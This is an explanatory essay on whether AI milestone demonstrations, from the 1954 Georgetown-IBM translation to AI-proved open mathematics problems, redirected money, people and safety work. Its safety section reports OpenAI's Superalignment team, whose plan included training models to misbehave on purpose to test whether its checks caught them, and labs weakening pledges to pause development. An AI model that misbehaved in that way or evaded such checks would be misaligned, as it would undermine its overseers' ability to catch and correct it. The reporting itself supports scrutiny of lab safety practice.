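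On this view, goal displacement occurred in mathematics before any AI company got involved. The profession had rewarded theorems for so long that a machine producing only theorems could appear to be doing the whole job. Bessis also describes how credit for a result can get in the way of understanding it. He once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. By claiming the result, he says, he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". If he is right, OpenAI may have done the same to hundreds of problems, since a mathematician who spends a year making one of its proofs readable gets no credit for solving the problem.

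The remedy would then lie partly with universities. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss it, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that academic incentives change as the relative value of different kinds of work shifts. Students at the California Institute of Technology changed a contest in the same spirit. They had planned for 100 teams to attack open problems with AI, using $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching sum from OpenAI. After several thousand people signed a letter of protest, the organisers and some of the critics agreed that teams should look for new proofs of old results instead. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* mentions one candidate, a 1963 proof of more than 250 pages. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the organisers and critics were starting their talks, and Anthropic and the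 organisers ended their partnership soon afterwards.

### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to do

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead formed an independent group and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Martin Hairer also joined. He had signed the declaration, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, expects AI companies to spin whatever the group says, but thinks mathematicians who refuse to give advice can hardly complain about the results.

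The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they continue, it asks them to release results promptly, in a repository that no AI company controls, and to publish the prompts, time and cost for each one. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve. Finally, it asks them to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, through existing non-profit institutions that decide how to spend the money.

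OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. It published the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing used, and promised to fund workshops. But it put the papers in its own repository, and gave prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects the claim that the release advanced the subject. It calls publishing more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request. The accusation is fair with regard to the testing, but the group had also asked companies to release any significant results they already had as soon as possible.

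### The case that mathematics gained

Some defenders of the releases reply that anyone may try to solve an open problem. Mathematicians published these problems for others to solve, and Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his. Henry Wilton, one of more than a hundred people quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), answers that mathematicians built up this stock of problems over decades and rely on it for long-term goals and as a yardstick. Both can be right. OpenAI did not need permission to solve the problems, but that does not show that mathematics benefited.

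Damon Binder's count from early December gives the best idea of the scale. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them.

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Binder also tests the suspicion that AI mostly finds clever counterexamples, which might settle a question without explaining much. Counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 and a quarter of the results people produced in the past decade. For the nine problems with usable data, finding a solution cost about $110 on average. Navier–Stokes, which Binder treats separately, cost an estimated $2.7 million.

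This makes it hard to dismiss the results as trivial or as a few lucky successes. It does not address the medallists' objection, however. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but deny that the number solved still measures what mathematicians want. Binder is also uneasy about the consequences and mentions invariant theory, a branch of algebra that faded after David Hilbert solved its main problems around 1890.

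A better argument that mathematics gained is that the proofs contain ideas people will use. Roman Sauer told *Proofs and Prompts* that one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. According to Leech and colleagues, the October result on the zeta function had a follow-up paper within days. Four other papers in the release cite the result.

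### Reading the proofs

Other mathematicians had a harder time. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), almost nobody understood any of the proofs when the October papers came out. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently find approximate answers even slightly better than the ones they find now. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

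On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson published the messages she sent on the first night. She wrote that the paper had irrelevant citations, centred on a strange new code, and was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. But when she asked GPT-6 Astra for the key properties of one component, it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. She still thinks a proof based on a more natural code may exist. She could also imagine a future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out.

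Her experience supports both sides. As the medallists had warned, OpenAI had published work that she could not follow unaided, though few readers in the world were better placed to do so. But the same technology helped her read it, and she found a question of her own to pursue. Perhaps because he had invented the trick, Sauer recognised it within a day or two.

Wilton expects checking and digesting the results in his field to take months. Henry Bradford, also quoted by Proofs and Prompts, worries more about students, who need years of practice before they can contribute and may no longer see a reason to start. Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are, work that a count of solved problems does not measure.

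### Evidence that would decide the matter

Two months is too soon to judge whether the science gained. In his work on invariants, Hilbert proved that certain finite lists exist without showing how to find them, and some contemporaries hardly considered the proof mathematics. It later became part of the foundations of modern algebra, while invariant theory went quiet for decades.

Binder's list could provide something close to the comparison group that Hill and Stein had for proteins. AI has solved about a third of the 300 most-discussed problems, and a problem's rank made little difference to whether AI solved it. Over the next few years, researchers could compare what happens around the solved problems with what happens around unsolved ones of similar rank and age. The comparison would be imperfect, because the solved problems may have been easier, and AI will probably solve many of the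 others before the comparison is finished.

AI can now write papers by the hundred, so better measures than paper counts would be how often people use a method from an AI proof on a different problem, how quickly the proof can be taught in a graduate course, and how many new conjectures appear that others find worth working on. If these measures fall around the solved problems but hold up elsewhere, the medallists were right that mass solving destroys fertile ground. If they rise, as research did on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold supplied, mathematics gained.

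Navier–Stokes is a narrower test of whether the science gained. If mathematicians learn from OpenAI's proof how a fluid can concentrate its energy in a shrinking vortex, they should be able to make some progress on the case with no outside force, even if only by showing why the same mechanism fails there.

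## Did money and people follow the demonstrations?

Claims that older landmark demonstrations moved money or people rarely have evidence as direct as OpenAI's dated account of its Navier–Stokes effort. Six such claims are worth checking against what the people in charge decided, when they decided it, and whether they cited the demonstration.

### Georgetown, IBM and the CIA

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had 250 dictionary entries and six rules. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, and the program chose between them by checking codes attached to neighbouring words. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". The program looked back, found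 a code on *nauka* ("science") and printed "of".

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes", so the program could have translated more like them with a larger dictionary. The others, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", needed codes written specifically for them. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause.

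Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, predicted that machines might translate important subjects in several languages within "five, perhaps three, years". Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was to attract research funds, and that he succeeded. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for a project with more than twenty researchers, which became the largest translation group in the United States.

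*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, the government committee led by John Pierce, lists the grants and puts federal spending on machine translation research at $19.8 million. The table sorts the main grants by fiscal year, which then ended in June. It leaves out the Army and Navy, which together spent about $2.3 million but reported some of it only as multi-year totals.

| Year to June | Air Force ($000) | National Science Foundation ($000) | CIA, for Georgetown ($000) | Total ($000) |
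|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 1956 | 400 | 61 | 65 | 526 |
| 1957 | 700 | 109 | 90 | 899 |
| 1958 | 800 | 174 | 160 | 1,134 |
| 1959 | 1,500 | 708 | 0 | 2,208 |
| 1960 | 1,400 | 299 | 178 | 1,877 |
| 1961 | 927 | 700 | 439 | 2,066 |
| 1962 | 561 | 1,060 | 438 | 2,059 |
| 1963 | 600 | 1,212 | 250 | 2,062 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 1,707 | 0 | 3,752 |
| 1965 | 680 | 538 | 0 | 1,218 |

Hutchins calls the CIA money the immediate result of the demonstration, but Georgetown's first grant is dated 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years later. The table lists only one grant in the first eighteen months after the demonstration, $18,700 to MIT.

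The CIA's account explains some of the delay. Borel (1960), *Machine Translation*, a senior CIA official's statement prepared for a committee of Congress, dates the agency's interest to 1951. CIA staff attended a conference on the subject at MIT in June 1952, which also turned Dostert from a sceptic into an enthusiast. Over the next two years or so, the agency considered proposals from several institutions, including MIT and Georgetown. In early 1955 it asked the Defense Department about one of Dostert's proposals. Defense officials declined to pay, but said they would be very interested once someone had "firmly established" that such a device was feasible. IBM had announced in a press release a year earlier that the demonstration established this.

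Borel mentions a "succession of proposals" from Dostert but not the demonstration. He attributes the spending to the Soviet Union publishing more science than the government could get competent people to translate. Gordin, in *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown*, likewise traces machine translation to the political pressures of the Cold War. Dostert also had the advantage of being a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles.

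On this evidence, the CIA would have funded translation research even without IBM's demonstration. The demonstration probably had more effect on who got the money. MIT had employed a researcher on the subject since 1951, while Dostert had no project until 1953. Without a working program to show, he would have struggled to win the agency's largest grants, even with a friend in charge.

Hutchins also credits the demonstration with starting research groups elsewhere, but some of his examples are weak. He includes the University of Washington, where by his own account work had begun soon after 1949. His evidence from the Soviet Union is better. Dmitrij Panov, who directed a scientific information institute in Moscow, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the program run. That October he surveyed the prospects for computing, and the survey prompted the KGB to support translation research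 at another Moscow institute. Work began within months, and by 1956 that institute had a small English–Russian program. Stalin's death in 1953 had also helped by ending official restrictions on this kind of research. By 1960 Borel was telling Congress that the Soviet programme was considerably larger than the American one.

Despite the funding, the new Georgetown team abandoned the method IBM had shown after examining the 1954 coding for a few months. Dostert then let four groups compete with different approaches.

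### What the Pierce committee ended

By the time Pierce's committee met in 1964, ten years had passed, twice as long as predicted. The committee found that nobody had produced a usable machine translation of ordinary scientific text without human editing. When Georgetown tried in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human one. In a test with physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

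The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences beside recent output and observed that the older ones read better. "TNT is produced from coal" is at least clear, while a later system based on Georgetown's work translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison made ten years of work look like a decline, although the later programs were attempting something much harder. Hutchins objects that the committee treated a small showcase as a fair standard for later systems. His objection is a little harsh, because the committee described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and said that good output on such text had no practical significance.

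Machine translation as a whole had not lost its American funding before Pierce's committee began work, though the committee's figures stop too soon to show how much it lost afterwards. People usually remember the committee's report as the end of that funding, but Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after it came out, thought sponsors had already been losing faith and reducing their spending for four or five years. The figures only partly support this. The Air Force cut its spending sharply after 1960, and the CIA's grants stopped in 1963, but the National Science Foundation made up the difference, and total spending peaked in the year to June 1964. The peak is partly due to timing, because the foundation made six large grants in the last month of that fiscal year. Even so, spending over 1964 and 1965 averaged about $2.5 million a year, more than in any earlier year.

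Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five research centres. That was about as much as the government had been spending on translation. He wanted sponsors to fund the work as science and stop expecting a translation machine soon.

### Seoul in March 2016

South Korea's response to AlphaGo was much faster and is better documented. On 17 March 2016, two days after the match against Lee Sedol ended, President Park Geun-hye held a "hastily-arranged" meeting with AI experts, according to Yonhap's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* (2016). The government announced the same day that it would spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on AI by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, agreed to join a new research institute. Park described AlphaGo as a wake-up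 call.

Reports from earlier that week show that officials were already preparing a five-year programme, which no government could design in two days. 中国新闻网's *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* (2016), a Chinese summary of Korean news published on 14 March, says the science ministry had set up a five-person AI team, which started work the previous week. The first game was on the Wednesday of that week, and the ministry could hardly have planned and staffed the team in the two days that remained. It may have begun after January, though, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. The same report says the ministry meant to publish its AI industry plan in April, so the match brought the announcement forward by at least two weeks. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, from the same week, also describes the ministry as speeding up its work.

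It may also have increased the sum, but by much less than a trillion won. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on how to divide the money, Lee Dong-wook (2016), of a government institute that evaluates research spending, worked out how much of it was new. The government was already spending 135.2 billion won on AI in 2016, under a budget that predated the match. Lee Dong-wook projected existing programmes forward to 2020 and got a total of 744.1 billion won, so only about 260 billion of the trillion, or some $220 million, was new.

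Machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won in 2016, about 2% of the total, while brain science received 47.6 billion. The experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important of the core technologies, and he recommended giving it much of the new money. He also reports that ministries and companies were competing fiercely for the funds, in some cases by relabelling existing projects as AI. This relabelling increases recorded AI spending without changing what anyone works on.

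More money followed. In August 2016 the government approved a 768 billion won AI project, and in May 2018 the science ministry announced a 2.2 trillion won budget running to 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. By then governments in many countries had AI plans, so the match explains less of this later funding.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

The investor Kai-Fu Lee's claim about China is larger and harder to support. He compares AlphaGo's victories to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he points out that China's State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The plan aimed for China's core AI industry to reach 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

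The dates suggest that AlphaGo's part was smaller. The State Council named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, according to a list of national strategies by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. In March 2017, two months before the Ke Jie match, China's science minister said that officials were drafting the new plan. The government also stopped Chinese websites from showing that match live, which seems inconsistent with treating it as a national wake-up call.

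The match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 could still have influenced both plans. But SPRi's list shows that the United States, where few people play Go, also published a national AI research strategy in October 2016, and that Japan, where Go is popular, set up an AI strategy council in April. Four governments with very different attachments to the game acted within nine months of one another. They had all seen the same advances in deep learning since 2012, which is a simpler explanation than the match. AlphaGo may still have made the argument easier for Chinese officials who already wanted a plan.

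### Races designed to move engineers

DARPA organised its driverless car races to redirect research. In 2000 Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. DARPA offered a $1 million prize to attract people who did not normally work for the military. In the first race, in March 2004, the best of 15 starters covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford University team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. Carnegie Mellon University won the last race, run in moving traffic on a closed air base in November 2007.

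Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with Thrun in charge. His team included Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Mike Montemerlo, who had led the software work on Stanford's 2005 car. When Google announced the project in October 2010, Thrun wrote on its blog that the company had recruited leading engineers from the DARPA races. The project later became Waymo. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, a self-driving truck company, and other veterans of the Carnegie Mellon team co-founded Argo AI and Nuro.

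This is strong evidence that the races redirected people, because Google itself said, within three years of the last race, where it had found the engineers it hired. University laboratories had been building self-steering cars since the 1980s, so the races did not create the field. They gave a few dozen engineers experience in making a complete vehicle work by a deadline, and they helped Google see whom to hire. DARPA awarded a total of $5.5 million in prizes, but the teams and their sponsors spent far more.

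The best-known engineers from the races went on to build taxis, lorries and delivery vehicles for private companies, not the military vehicles Congress had wanted. The armed forces came nowhere near the target for 2015.

### Watson goes into medicine

IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in programmes broadcast from 14 to 16 February 2011. On 17 February IBM and the speech-software company Nuance announced an agreement to adapt it for medicine. They must have been negotiating before the broadcasts, so IBM had arranged to use the publicity from the victory rather than getting the idea from it.

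In January 2014 IBM created a Watson division with a promised $1 billion and about 2,000 staff, and in 2015 it added another unit, Watson Health. It then spent about $4 billion on health-data companies, including $2.6 billion on Truven Health Analytics. Few of these acquisitions had much to do with answering quiz questions. Truven sold analyses of insurance claims, and Merge Healthcare, another purchase, made software for storing medical scans.

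Watson's method did not suit cancer treatment well. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer that someone has already written down, but a cancer patient's records are long and inconsistent, and doctors may disagree about the right treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson adviser, and university auditors found that doctors there had never used it to treat patients. In 2022, IBM sold most of Watson Health's data and products to an investment firm for more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg.

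Watson also had an imitator in South Korea, where the science ministry announced in May 2013 that a computer would be the country's quiz champion in 2017. Of the six cases, this is the closest a government came to copying the demonstration itself.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the only product launch among the six cases, on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had reassigned several groups to work on AI products, citing an internal memo and a recording. Pichai later said that he had not issued a code red himself, though others might have used the phrase in emails. Whether or not there was a formal code red, the memo is strong evidence of redirection because it is a dated internal record of reassigned staff.

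Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. On 20 April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, under Demis Hassabis. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress by combining their people and computing power.

Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, but had not given the public free access to it. It also had two laboratories training separate large models at great expense, and would probably have had to combine some of that work eventually. ChatGPT made releasing a chatbot and combining the work urgent because it threatened Google's search business, which provided most of its revenue. AlphaGo had won the most famous AI match since Deep Blue without causing a comparable reorganisation at Google. A commercial threat seems to move people inside a large company faster than a prestigious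 win does.

### Mathematicians at AI companies

Some mathematicians have also moved to AI companies since the models began to do well at mathematics. Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist at the University of Virginia, joined the start-up Axiom Math in late 2025. Its founder, Carina Hong, had been a student in his summer research programme. Levent Alpöge has moved to Anthropic.

Ono's case points to an earlier and less public influence on such moves than the Olympiad golds of July 2025. In May 2025 he attended a meeting in Berkeley where about thirty mathematicians tried to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. He told Scientific American that he gave it a question suitable for a doctoral thesis and watched it find the answer in about ten minutes. A specialist learns more from such a test than from a medal, because he knows how hard his own question is. But the test does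 not show why Ono took the job, and having taught the founder may have mattered just as much.

Investors had also committed money before the gold-medal results. The start-up Harmonic announced $100 million in new funding on 10 July 2025, nine days before OpenAI announced its result. The moves of a few famous mathematicians are also weak evidence about the profession as a whole. To show that the demonstrations drew mathematicians out of universities, someone would need to count departures from university departments each year and check whether they rose after July 2025, or after the wave of solved problems that began in May 2026.

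### Cause, acceleration or excuse

The evidence that a demonstration caused a shift is strongest for the DARPA races. Without them, Google would have had no obvious group of people to hire in 2009, and the company said it recruited from them. Watson's victory also had an effect, since IBM would not have given the name to a health business if nobody had heard of it. But IBM already wanted to sell AI to hospitals, so the broadcasts probably changed the size and branding of the venture more than its direction.

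ChatGPT hastened changes at Google that were likely anyway. The Georgetown demonstration probably did the same for translation research, and it also steered CIA money to Dostert.

The AlphaGo match led South Korea to announce its fund earlier and may have added about a quarter of the money. It also gave the government an excuse to present the other three quarters, which was existing spending, as a response to AlphaGo. China had been moving toward its 2017 plan since 2015, and the claim that AlphaGo caused the plan rests mainly on an investor's retelling. There is not yet enough evidence to say what role demonstrations played in the mathematicians' case.

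All six cases are well known because they had consequences, but some other landmark demonstrations changed little and are mostly forgotten. In July 1979 a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon beat the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. No computer had beaten a reigning world champion at any board game before, but no government announced a fund in response. In 1995 two researchers from the same university crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. The car industry carried on as before, and DARPA held its first driverless-car race nine years later.

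## Did safety work lose attention?

Critics claim that races to public milestones left AI labs with fewer safety staff, less computing power for safety research or less attention to it from their leaders than they would otherwise have had. By that standard, a safety team that doubles in a year when it would have tripled without a race is still smaller because of the race. A lab may also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to any milestone, such as a rival's new product.

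### What the founders promised

DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI well before the company was famous. Shane Legg, who started it with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, told an interviewer the following year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google agreed, but never published a list of the board's members.

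OpenAI began in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. According to The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, its founders wanted to build an intellect far superior to any human's, and to do so more safely than a big technology company would. They made OpenAI a nonprofit so it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and promised to do their research openly. In April 2018, while its engineers were working on Dota 2, OpenAI published a charter that warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead.

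These promises make it possible to tell when a lab has fallen short of its own standard. They are less useful for estimating what would have happened without the milestone demonstrations, because the founders made them before knowing how much their research would cost.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its most specific promise on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would have four years to work out how to make AI systems follow human intentions even when they are much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. To check their methods, the researchers would train some models to misbehave and see whether their tests caught the worst cases. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so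 far to the problem over those four years.

The wording of OpenAI's 20% pledge was vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last. Depending on the reading, the team's share of the computing power OpenAI had secured could be anywhere from 1% to 20% in the first year.

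Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between meetings. By these accounts, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though it had far less than it was promised. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the figure at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That fits the most lenient reading of the pledge, but OpenAI is unlikely to have advertised 20% if it meant so little.

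OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

Other safety researchers left too. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Some of them continued safety research elsewhere. Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

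OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by emphasising rigorous testing of the models the company was building over theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that moving the safety researchers into the wider research division could help, but granted that critics had reason for doubt. Researchers who sit next to the engineers training a model may influence it more than a separate team could, but they are also easier to reassign when a deadline approaches.

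OpenAI made another similar change in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, as its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers had publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic in February.

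The Superalignment case is the best evidence that a leading lab gave safety less than it had promised, but it does not establish whether a milestone demonstration contributed.

### Products, politics and landmarks

Leike blamed the products OpenAI sold, and the timing supports him. OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference and the week Leike resigned. The Washington Post reported in July that staff had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. This race for public attention probably did hurt safety work, but GPT-4o was a product with no set task to pass.

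Company politics also played a part. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after that, because it had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning. Kahn doesn't report any of them mentioning a contest or a milestone.

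The landmark projects offer little support for the claim. In June 2017, between AlphaGo's last big match and OpenAI's first win at Dota 2, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI jointly published a method for training AI from human preferences. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one, and the system learns what they want. Leike and Legg co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI later used the method to help train ChatGPT. Both labs could evidently do important safety research while training programs to win games, although they might have done more without the games.

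A core team of three spent a couple of months on the push for Olympiad gold in 2025, a year after Superalignment had closed. The Navier–Stokes effort used far more computing power. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates its cost at $15 million or more, well above Binder's estimate of $2.7 million. Even the higher figure is small for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. OpenAI says it moved agents from the other Millennium problems to speed up the proof, and its account does not mention taking anything from safety research.

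Nobody seems to have documented a lab moving people, computing power or management time from safety work to a milestone demonstration, so the claim of direct displacement is unproven. It could still be true, because labs rarely publish their internal budgets, and refused requests for chips don't appear in public records. Internal records that would settle the question probably exist. For example, OpenAI's quarterly allocations for spring and summer 2025 would show whether safety teams lost computing power while the company was pursuing Olympiad gold.

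The evidence is better for an indirect effect, which also began with Dota. In August 2017 an early OpenAI program beat a leading professional in a one-against-one version of the game. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, responded that it was time for the organisation's next step and called the win "the triggering event", according to correspondence that OpenAI published during its legal dispute with him. He and the other founders were already discussing a for-profit company, because they expected to need far more money for computing power. Those talks failed, but in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which raised money from Microsoft. OpenAI then had to satisfy investors and, eventually, sell products.

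On this account, the Dota win helped create the commercial pressure that Leike complained about seven years later. But at most it brought the change forward. The founders would have needed the money anyway once they decided to train very large models, and Pachocki considers language modelling more important to that decision than games.

### More safety work, but a smaller share

Safety's share of published AI research has risen. In one count, a language model classified 0.3% of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences as safety papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers a much wider collection of articles, reports an especially big jump in 2023, though safety was still a very small part of AI research that year.

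The figures depend on what counts as safety. Training from human preferences began as safety research and is now a standard way to make a chatbot useful. By another count, papers on it went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety research has boomed if all of these papers are included, but the increase is much smaller if they are left out as ordinary engineering. Conference papers also come largely from universities, so they are a poor guide to what happens inside the labs.

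Estimated staffing also grew. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research. The real increase was smaller, because the 2025 method also gives higher numbers for earlier years. In August 2024, researchers on DeepMind's main safety team wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. The team had therefore almost doubled while Google was racing to catch up with ChatGPT and DeepMind was preparing AlphaProof for the Olympiad.

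Growth of this kind does not show that safety research is keeping up. If a lab's computing power doubles every year while the amount it gives to safety research grows by half, safety's share falls by a quarter each year.

| Year | Whole lab | Safety research | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 3 | 400 | 45 | 11% |
| 4 | 800 | 67.5 | 8% |

By the fourth year, the safety researchers have more than three times as much computing power as they started with, but less than half their original share. Their manager can truthfully report record investment in safety even though a critic would be right that the lab is giving it less priority. OpenAI's pledge allowed the same decline in share because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. At this lab, a fixed 20 units a year would be 2.5% of the total by year four.

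The total matters most if safety researchers are trying to solve a single scientific problem, such as how to tell whether a model is lying, because that problem doesn't get harder as the company grows. Safety's share of the lab matters more for testing, because every new model and use needs checking, and a team that grows more slowly than the rest of the lab will fall behind. Neither figure shows what safety researchers would have received without a race.

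Outside assessments mostly rate the labs poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The table shows the overall summer 2026 grades from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
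| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Fail |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its lowest marks for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company got more than a C−, and most got a D or worse. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. In the previous edition, in December 2025, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025).

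The institute has called for pauses in AI development, and several of its reviewers have warned about AI for years, so they were likely to mark strictly. Their judgement matters less for the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. This is good evidence that rivalry between labs weakens safety commitments. But the companies are competing to have the most capable models, and they would probably be doing so even if there were no mathematics medals to win.

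### Demonstrations as warnings

Some people turned to safety work because an AI system startled them. The clearest case is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said that ChatGPT convinced him in early 2023 that human-level AI might be much nearer than he had believed. He turned his research towards safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit safety laboratory. Like Pachocki in his account of AlphaGo, Bengio identifies the event, the date and the work he gave up.

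Governments reacted to ChatGPT too. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, citing ChatGPT as an example. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests models from the leading labs. The original announcement was at least as much about helping British industry adopt AI, so the money was not purely a response to danger. Together with the jump in safety papers in 2023, these cases suggest that ChatGPT drew a good deal of attention to safety. But it also set off the commercial race Leike complained about, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

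The case for AlphaGo is weaker. Aaronson calls it the first of the "rumblings" that led to the present, but he started working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) six years after the match, when he took leave from his university to join OpenAI. He writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he spent the leave on what became the Superalignment team and later received a three-year grant to build a research group in Texas. Safety research also had funding before AlphaGo. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for it in January 2015, when no program had yet beaten a professional Go player without a head start.

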